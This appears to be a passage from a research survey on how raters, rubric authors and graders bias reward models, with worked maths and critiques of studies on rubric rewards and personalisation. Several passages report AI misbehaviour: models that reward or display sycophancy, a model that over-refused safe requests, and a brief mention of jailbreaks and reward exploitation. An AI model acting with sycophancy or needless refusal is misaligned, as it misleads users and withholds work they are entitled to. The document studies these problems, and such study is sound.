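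The researchers invented four rules, each prohibiting three features. For each rule, crowd workers judged 2,000 photographs or short texts. One group saw the features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. If a worker reported any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

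| Dataset | Rule | Example of a feature | Extra violations from feature questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure | Under 8 points |
| Meal | Policy for school meals | High sugar content | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Dogs allowed in an apartment building | Large size | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Guidelines for an online forum | Obscene language | Under 8 points |

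The last column shows how much higher the average share of "violation" verdicts was when workers were asked only about features. The gap was widest on unclear cases. In the Meal dataset, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 38% of photographs, and on 63% of those where workers in the feature group often disagreed with each other.

Part of the gap could come from the formula. If a worker wrongly reports each of three features 10% of the time, they will report at least one for 27% of harmless items. But the feature group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the rule group did. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since someone who has just answered "no violation" has little reason to select a feature. In a smaller check, however, judging the violation before or after the features made no significant difference.

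Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told a third group why they were asking about the features, for instance that the clothes should suit an office or school, and its labels still differed from the rule group's. For online comments, the added context widened the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone, but they did not test this directly.

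The effect also appeared in models trained on the labels. Models trained on feature reports flagged too many violations when the researchers tested them against people's direct judgments. Training on feature reports reduced accuracy about as much as adding random errors to 20 to 40% of the training labels.

None of the four datasets contained model outputs, and the workers had no detailed definitions of the features, so the size of the gap in a chatbot rubric is unknown. The direction of the gap should still concern developers who build rubrics from factual checks, whether people or language models apply them. For example, if OpenAI had counted every "yes" to its narrower questions about InstructGPT's answers as a violation, it might have penalised answers the same raters would have accepted.

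Like rater severity, greater strictness matters less if it affects all answers equally. Leniency could be less even, because raters may give the benefit of the doubt more readily to answers they agree with. A question about features leaves less room for that. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine whether leniency depends on raters' views. A developer could test this by having people with known positions judge the same political answers both ways.

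The study also doesn't settle which method is right, as it acknowledges. When raters apply a developer's policy, the developer can judge a sample of answers and see which method comes closer to those judgments. If feature questions prove too strict, the formula could require two features instead of one, or raters could report how serious a feature is, not just whether it is present. When raters represent a community, direct judgments are the better guide to what the community would punish.

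### The views of the rubric's author

Detailed guidelines can replace the differing views of many raters with the view of one author, and no one can detect this from agreement figures. An experiment by Wessel and colleagues shows how much an author's choice of definition can matter. Participants rated the same articles using different definitions of linguistic bias, all three taken from existing research. The average rating was 3.77 out of 6 among participants who looked for biased word choice, 3.40 among those who looked for grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 among those who looked for demeaning labels. Participants found the definitions about equally clear.

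The largest difference between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and about 0.2 for political and contextual bias, so the choice of definition doesn't always matter much. But an author who wanted a set of articles to look less biased could have chosen the narrowest definition of linguistic bias and defended it with citations.

Examples in instructions can themselves influence what people write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 collections of test questions that crowd workers had written for language models. On average, the most common word pattern among the examples in a collection's instructions appeared in 73% of those examples and about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. In one collection, 36% of the examples and 59% of the workers' questions asked "What is the name" of something. The researchers examined two collections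 further and found that the pattern was much rarer when workers had seen no examples.

Those workers wrote questions rather than judged answers, so the study supports a conclusion about rubrics only by analogy. Imitating an example's wording is also easier than absorbing its author's politics. But a rater who is unsure what "slanted" means has good reason to study the examples. If every slanted example in a rubric argues for higher taxes, raters may learn to look for that position and miss slant in arguments for lower taxes. The rubric's author may not intend this, and may have chosen the examples because they came to mind first.

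Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each worker a different random selection. Adding more examples may not help, since workers amplified the pattern in the examples even in several datasets with relatively many of them. Someone writing a political rubric could pair the examples so that each fault appears in one answer from the left and one from the right.

A written rubric has an advantage over raters' private opinions because people can read it. Röttger and colleagues argue that guidelines make the chosen view visible, so that others can challenge it. They can do so only if the developer publishes the guidelines or at least shows them to people likely to object. Readers may also miss a slant they share with the rubric's author. A more demanding check would be to have people on opposite sides of an issue each write a rubric, give the two rubrics to randomly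 assigned raters, and compare which answers the raters prefer. If the two groups prefer different answers, the rubric writers' views have affected the labels, even if raters using the same rubric agree with each other.

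## How a reward model absorbs the make-up of its rater pool

Developers usually pool raters' choices and train one reward model on them, whatever instructions the raters received. The training data contain the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater chose, but nothing about the rater. So when groups of raters disagree, the model's scores depend on how many raters came from each group.

### Two groups in two pools

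The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two reward scores, g = r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>, into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>)

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. With enough comparisons of the same two answers, the gap g between their scores settles at g = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose answer A.

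Suppose answer A defends rent control and answer B criticises it. Tenants choose A with probability 0.9 and landlords with probability 0.1. In a pool of 60% tenants and 40% landlords, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, which gives a gap of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. The table compares this with a pool of 80% tenants and with two factual items, on which A is correct.

| Item | A's win rate, 60/40 pool | Gap | A's win rate, 80/20 pool | Gap |
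|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, groups opposed | 58% | 0.32 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Fact, both groups right 90% of the time | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Fact, tenants right 90% and landlords 60% | 78% | 1.27 | 84% | 1.66 |

On the opinion item, the gap more than triples although no rater has changed their mind. On the factual item, the pool's make-up makes no difference if both groups are equally accurate. If they aren't, it changes how strongly the reward model favours the right answer. A balanced pool doesn't guarantee a politically neutral reward model. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on true and false statements, with no political comparisons, and the models still leaned left.

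With equal numbers of tenants and landlords, the gap on the opinion item is zero. It would also be zero if every rater had tossed a coin, so a gap of zero doesn't show whether the public is divided or indifferent.

The last stage of training can turn a narrow majority among raters into a near-certain answer from the model. In theory, fully optimising the language model multiplies its odds of writing A instead of B by e<sup>g/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes each answer equally often, the 60/40 pool produces a model that defends rent control 96% of the time. In practice, training may stop well short of this, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

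### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed and passing influences such as the day of the week.

They prove that ordinary preference learning combines these hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the reward model can learn any scores, and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

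This can favour an answer with lower average utility, meaning it is worth less to people on average. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 point and raises each low-income user's by 9. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point. But 80% of raters choose the answer without it, so the reward model gives that answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

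A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much. If low-income users gained only 2 points, leaving out the grant would be better on average, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings of utility would make this possible, but they warn that averages can give dangerous weight to a few people with extreme preferences.

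The Borda count can rank one answer first when a majority of raters prefer another. In a hypothetical case with three answers, 60% of raters are in one group and 40% in another.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

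Most raters prefer A to B, and A has by far the highest average utility, but the reward model ranks B first because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, the model would rank A first, so the ranking depends on which other answers the developer includes.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first.

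Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by how far the resulting model's average utility can fall below the best achievable level. In the worst case, this shortfall under standard RLHF can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities, or have no limit. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time, has the best worst-case guarantee. In the three-answer case it would pick A, but it would still leave out the Pell Grant because it also relies on comparisons.

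When hidden influences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average utility. Carelessness may add noise of this kind, but political disagreement is concentrated on particular answers.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training fits these ranges to the labels. A wide range suggests that something the data doesn't record, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

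The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data did not indicate which instructions applied to which labels. In the version of the reward model that outputs a mean and a variance, the answers accounted for 89% of the variance in scores after training on helpfulness labels alone, and 77% after training on harmlessness labels alone. With the combined data the figure fell to 53%, as expected if the model's outputs reflected the conflict between the two sets of labels.

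The ranges can also make a chatbot safer. The researchers tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The version with evenly spaced scores did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers used its average scores, but in 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each range. It judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

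Those raters disagreed because they had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects differences in values. Using the bottom of the range could also cause problems on political questions. If a minority of raters reject the statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, the statement's range will be wide, and a developer who uses the bottom of it might end up with a chatbot that avoids saying Biden won. The range shows that raters disagree, but not which raters disagree or whether they are mistaken.

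### Training on American and British raters

A Stanford experiment tested whether a model picks up the opinions of its raters' country from conversations that are not about politics. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers, and left out conversations that participants had been asked to have about values or controversial topics. For each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on about 600 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

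They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula but needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, relative to the starting model.

The US and UK models then wrote 290 texts in response to 30 neutral prompts, and the researchers compared 22 features of style, such as length and punctuation. The average divergence was 0.147, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks, but the other 19 features showed no reliable difference. A classifier using all 22 features identified the right model 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

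Even this modest divergence may overstate the effect of nationality. The researchers sorted about 150 texts from each model into 50 bins per feature, and with so few texts, even two identical models would appear to differ. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a divergence of 0.05 to 0.1. A better baseline would be the divergence between two models trained on different groups of American raters.

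The researchers tested the models' opinions by comparing their answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in the four countries. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). None was reliably closer to its own raters' country than to the others.

That comparison is a poor test of transfer. Every model started out closer to American and British opinion, so even if training had changed nothing, the US and UK models would appear to favour their own countries and the Chilean and Mexican models would appear to disfavour theirs. The researchers found this pattern. Comparing different models against the same country's opinion is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the UK model slightly outperformed the Chilean one, by 0.0024, which also counts against transfer.

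The result is some evidence against a strong indirect effect, in which a model learns a country's politics from its raters' preferences about ordinary answers. It doesn't rule out a weaker one. Six hundred pairs may be too few to change the opinions a model learned in pretraining, and a model this small may respond differently from a large one. Country is also a crude measure of opinion, since Americans disagree with each other about most political issues. Above all, the experiment is of little use for judging the rent-control example, in which raters compare political answers and their labels directly reflect their disagreement.

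### Training and testing on the same quality

Raters' backgrounds had a clearer effect in a study that trained and tested models on the same quality. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They used DPO to train seven language models separately on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group.

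Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was about as large. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. None of these differences carried over from emotional awareness to toxicity or the reverse. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. The effect stayed close to what raters had judged, which is consistent with the Stanford result.

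An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the way it judges emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. The scores therefore show that training on different groups' ratings produced different models, but not that one group's ratings were better.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority verdict and 0.039 for training only on answers where all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the methods also differed in how much training data they used. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all roughly tripled the number of examples. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement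 left very little data. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229), which suggests that much of the benefit came from preserving degrees of toxicity rather than each rater's view.

### More varied answers to choose from

Raters can't choose an answer they don't see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday chatbot requests. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values. For someone struggling with a loss, one answer might offer comfort through faith and another might say that healing takes time.

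People within every country varied widely in the values they preferred. The researchers then collected English answers to the same requests from 21 language models and found that they covered only 41% of the range of people's preferences. Nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

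The researchers also tested whether models could learn different values from PRISM's prompts. When fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, they beat their starting versions on a target value about half the time, no better than chance. When fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers from a single model, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time. This could also explain the Stanford result, because choices between PRISM's answers would reveal little about national opinion if those answers hardly differed in values.

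One objection to this test is that GPT-4o, not people, both chose the preferred answers and judged whether training had worked. Zhang and colleagues reply that they used the same judge in every condition, so its errors don't explain why varied answers worked better. This is a good defence of the comparison between datasets, but it doesn't show that a model can learn values equally well from people's choices, which are less consistent.

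The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least 10 people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a question. Even with varied answers, developers have to decide what to do about the division. A single reward model trained on these comparisons would still combine them by Borda count.

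### A model for each person

Personalised models avoid having to choose one preferred answer for everyone. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after the participants first rated chatbot answers. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The base model was an ordinary version of Llama, mostly with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model was trained further on all PRISM participants' preferences. The personalised model was trained similarly but also learned a short numerical code for each person. The prompted model received a written description of the participant instead.

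| Model | Share of first choices | Later rating out of 100, compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own. Participants rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, and were not significantly more likely to rank it first after a full conversation. The benefits of fine-tuning didn't vary significantly by type of conversation, so the study provides no evidence that personalisation helps more on controversial topics.

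Kirk and colleagues respond to the objection that such a small gain isn't worth a separate code for every user. They suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, because people who ask about different topics teach it different things. If participants returned to the same topics two years later, the pooled model would already suit them. The personalised model also kept more of its advantage over the base model than the pooled model did after the researchers adjusted for longer answers.

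A more serious objection is that personalised models may tell people what they want to hear. Both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others and did more to form a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both traits. The researchers accept this concern and warn that short-term ratings may favour behaviour that harms people later. The pooled model showed the same problem, so personalisation is not its only cause, but the study can't show how either model would affect someone's opinions over months of use.

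Personalising by demographics works poorly, although it would avoid the need for each person's ratings. Prompted models given only demographic information had an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the personalised model. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives a possible reason. When AI judges received a demographic profile, all their ratings tended to move in one direction, which often wasn't the direction in which the group differed from other people. For politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the right direction.

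### Equal approval from opposing sides

A developer who wants one answer for everyone can count each side's approval separately. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines a neutral answer as one with **maximum equal approval**, which means that the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

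Stray rejects the alternative of training a model never to change anyone's vote. Good arguments should sometimes change people's minds, and such training could reward the model for hiding those arguments.

In the later study of 20 political issues, Stray and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure. They first discarded any answer if another had higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other, then chose the remaining answer with the smallest approval gap between the sides. They selected GPT's balanced answer this way on 12 issues. Every issue had at least one answer with approval above 0.60 on both sides.

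This procedure doesn't depend on how many raters come from each side, whereas an average over all raters does. In a pool that is 60% conservative, GPT's balanced answers have an average approval of 0.68 across the 20 issues, compared with 0.64 for its conservative answers. Once conservatives make up more than about 78% of the pool, the conservative answers have the higher average. Equal approval would favour the balanced answers in either pool, provided each side has enough raters to measure its approval reliably.

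Equal approval could reward false balance. If one side is wrong about who won an election, an answer may have to be vague about the result to get both sides' approval. Stray and colleagues limit the method to disputes about values, such as whether to support a carbon tax, and exclude factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They also suggest that trying to satisfy opponents would encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Someone still has to decide which questions are about values, and many political questions involve both values and facts.

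Another objection is that some people disapprove of any answer that includes the other side's view. On police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own case. Stray and colleagues reply that the average drop in approval across all issues was under 10%, and that it is better for opponents to share a trusted source than for each side to have its own. They don't think every AI system has to be neutral.

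The procedure could also give raters a reason to exaggerate. If one side withheld approval from balanced answers, the point of equal approval would shift towards answers that side prefers. Participants in the study had little reason to do this, because their ratings didn't train a model.

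## Rewards scored by rubric instead of by overall preference

Approval ratings, like choices between answers, leave the developer to guess what the rater was reacting to. A developer can instead score each answer on many separate criteria, such as accuracy or how fully it argues the conservative case, and combine the scores with a formula. A language model called a grader usually does the scoring, and the reward is a weighted sum:

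reward = w<sub>1</sub> × score<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × score<sub>2</sub> + …

An ordinary reward model can learn from any feature of an answer that predicts raters' choices. A rubric-based reward depends only on the answer's score on each criterion and the criteria's weights, so a bias in raters' labels can enter only through the choice of criteria and the weights the developer fits to those labels. The grader may also add its own biases.

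The earlier pool of 80% tenants and 20% landlords chooses an answer defending rent control (A) over one criticising it (B) 74% of the time. A developer who fits weights to such choices might get these results, which are invented.

| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Develops the case for rent control | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |
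| Develops the case against rent control | 1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| **Reward** | **4.30** | **3.25** | |

An ordinary reward model would learn the same gap of 1.05 from this pool. With the rubric, the developer can see where the gap comes from and set both political weights to 0.275, which makes the rewards equal. Equal weights wouldn't correct for a biased grader. If the grader gave A a 4 for accuracy because of its conclusion, A would lead by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater would prefer it.

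### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used separate criteria to train OpenAI models to handle unsafe requests. In one experiment, people ranked replies to requests related to self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers use this case to argue that raters fall back on personal biases when instructions don't give enough detail. The raters may simply have pictured an American user.

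The method breaks the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the formula adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model score + w<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>φ<sub>N</sub>

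Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. The researchers wrote rules that ranked, for example, a polite refusal above a judgmental one and both above a reply with forbidden content. They then generated replies of each kind and chose weights that made the total reward follow the ranking. The ranking therefore came from the researchers' rules rather than from raters' overall choices. Raters' choices still affected the total reward, because the ordinary reward model was trained on people's judgments of helpfulness. They also affected the weights, which were chosen to correct that model's scores wherever those scores did not follow the ranking.

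The table shows how team members who knew the policy well judged the trained models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only if both are high.

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

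F1 gives safety and usefulness equal weight. A developer who cared mainly about avoiding unsafe content would prefer the model trained on human safety ratings.

The comparison also changes both who judged the responses and how, because people gave overall scores from 1 to 7 while a language model judged separate statements. To isolate the effect of the rubric, the researchers would have needed people to judge the same statements. The people also had detailed guidelines and several months of experience with similar prompts, so this is not a comparison of vague and detailed instructions.

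The weak result for human ratings may have had little to do with raters' views. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which only a third of the safe prompts came with a low-rated refusal. They added more such refusals before running the comparison in the table, but the model still refused too often.

### A rubric without gender

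University admissions provide a cleaner test of whether a rubric can keep out a known bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers then biased the scores by raising men's and lowering women's, each by an average of 2.5 points in the most extreme version.

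They then trained statistical models to predict the unfair scores. Some models used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Others used only 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of recommendation letters. Language models scored the applications on these measures.

To test for gender bias, the researchers changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predictions. Their formula for the embedding models closely matched the measured bias. It implies that in the most extreme version, an application would score about 3.9 points higher with a man's details than with a woman's. The rubric models showed almost no difference.

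Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the applications did not fully hide the applicants' gender. A model could tell a randomly chosen man's application from a woman's 99.6% of the time with the original embeddings, and 81.2% of the time with those clues removed.

The embedding models predicted the unfair scores more accurately than the rubric models did, but the rubric models came closer to the original scores. Developers who choose a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices may therefore pick the one that has best learned the raters' biases.

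The setting suited the method because the rubric covered nearly everything the admissions officers considered, and the researchers treated the original scores as correct. Isley and colleagues also warn that biased labels can distort the weights of legitimate criteria. If women are more likely to have worked in public service, scores biased against women could lower the weight on public service. The model would then penalise women even though no criterion mentions gender. In their data, however, the share of women among the top-ranked applicants stayed stable even when the added bias was large.

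### From Claude's constitution to 329 criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the idea to chatbot answers. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. About 60% of the criteria concern being helpful or avoiding harm. The experiments used 89 of them, chosen because their scores varied enough to distinguish the answers or because the researchers planned to adjust their weights.

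The researchers revised the criteria so that each measured one behaviour. For example, they replaced a criterion for political balance with one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and another for how fully it develops right-leaning ones. Together, the two criteria distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

Human preferences had some influence on the wording of the criteria. When the researchers revised a criterion, they checked that the revision hadn't reversed the difference between its average scores for answers that Anthropic's crowd workers had preferred and for answers the workers had rejected.

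Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of candidate answers on the criteria. Each model also read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings.

Finally, Gaebler and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest reward for each prompt and trained the model to imitate those selections. This is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, where a model can find new answers that exploit flaws in the reward. They acknowledge that they don't know how their rubric would perform in reinforcement learning.

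### Finding and removing a reward for sycophancy

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma therefore tended to rank sycophantic answers higher, although it had just been given a constitution that discourages them.

Praise alone doesn't count as sycophancy under this criterion, because a poem may deserve it. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model and checks whether the verdict changes. A second criterion, "performative independence", covers verdicts that move away from what the user wants to hear.

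The researchers subtracted a penalty for both behaviours from the reward. They then had the trained models rate poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked the work. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between ratings of liked and disliked work in all three models. They also reduced it for written arguments, which were not part of the training. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes missed sycophancy.

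Sharma and colleagues had to analyse 15,000 pairs of answers to find a similar preference in Anthropic's data. Here it was visible in the fitted weights, and the researchers could correct it without collecting new labels, but only because the rubric already had a criterion for sycophancy.

The researchers also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. Under this constraint, sycophancy cannot increase the reward. The constrained version gave similar results in the other experiments. They exempted the two political criteria because neither kind of argument is desirable or undesirable in itself.

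### Adding gender bias to the labels

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the labels. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women make up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

At first, 52% to 58% of the preferred recommendations matched gender stereotypes, depending on the model. The researchers then raised this share, to as much as 100%, by reversing preferences that did not match.

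They used the biased labels to train five ordinary neural reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and to refit the rubric's weights. They then used each reward to select answers for training a language model. As the labels became more biased, language models trained with the neural rewards made substantially more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The same pattern appeared when the models recommended films to men and women, although the biased labels concerned only jobs.

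The rubric's criterion for discrimination explains much of this result. It measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, not which gender gets which job. Through this criterion, the reward can penalise or encourage unequal treatment in general, but it can't favour stereotypes over their opposites. A preference for stereotypes could enter only through other criteria that correlate with stereotyped recommendations.

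The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The neural reward models learned from 400 pairs, all about jobs, while the rubric's weights came from about 800 rankings. Only 200 of those rankings concerned jobs, and the researchers left the rest unbiased. This additional data could explain part of the rubric's stability. The researchers also did only one training run per setting.

### Would a rubric keep out raters' political views?

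These experiments don't test that question directly. The gender bias was synthetic, and the original rankings came from AI models rather than people. Reversing preferences at random, in one direction and on one kind of question, is much simpler than how people with different politics judge answers about taxes, abortion and policing.

Politics is also harder than gender to leave out of a rubric. An admissions officer can ignore an applicant's gender when setting criteria, but an answer about abortion has political content whatever the criteria are. The rubric based on Claude's constitution measures that content directly, so labels from mostly liberal raters could raise the weight on liberal arguments.

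When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three models shifted towards conservative positions. They also shifted in seven areas that the training had left out, including abortion and guns. Adjusting the weights in either direction could make Gemma and Qwen at least as liberal or as conservative as the most extreme existing models in the comparison. The researchers measured the models' leanings with GPT-5.6 Luna, which predicted whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more, so the results depend on how accurate its predictions are for both groups.

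A developer could look for a learned political preference by comparing the two political weights. But the preference might also be spread across criteria that don't mention politics. For example, liberal raters might reward concern for vulnerable people, and conservative raters might reward respect for personal responsibility. Small changes to several such weights would be hard to spot among 89, and some might reflect a reasonable view of what makes a good answer. A biased weight on public service in the admissions study is a similar case.

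Some evidence suggests that criteria overlap in this way. Raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed strongly towards conservative arguments. Deleting the two political criteria could therefore make a political preference harder to find without removing it.

Researchers could test this by asking people with known positions, such as the participants in Stray and colleagues' study of approval, to rank political answers, then fitting separate weights for each side. A developer could correct the bias easily if the two sets of weights differed only on the political criteria, but if they differed on many other criteria, the developer would have to decide which differences were biases.

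### Whose views the grader brings

Even with the right weights, the scores could reflect the grader's leanings. If the grader is a language model, researchers can look for these leanings by comparing its labels with those of different groups of people.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three language models label online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness. They compared these labels with those of individual people whose gender, race and education they knew. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with other raters in one of the two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among raters about a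 text was a far better predictor of the models' agreement with them than the raters' demographics were.

Brown and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data. They divided raters into White and non-White, although the safety labels in DICES show that groups within those categories can differ greatly. They didn't compare raters by politics, and the texts were written by people rather than chatbots.

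Other researchers have found clearer differences. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which most models' judgments were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. It also cites work by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings matched some demographic groups significantly better than others. In their own experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, Schäfer and colleagues found that describing a person's gender, race and age in the prompt notably influenced the labels. But developers can't rely on such profiles to correct a grader, since the earlier *LLM-as-a-Demographic* study found that profiles often moved ratings in the wrong direction.

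These studies do not show whether graders lean politically when they score chatbot answers. A developer could check by having people on both sides of an issue score a sample of political answers using the grader's criteria. If the grader's accuracy scores were consistently closer to one side's, changing the weights on political arguments would not fix the problem.

### Shared scores, different priorities

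Using several graders helps only if they have different biases. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when the models disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, excluding two models whose judgments depended heavily on answer order.

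In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about a home workout was better, even though they largely agreed about the answers' qualities. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment found the other more insightful.

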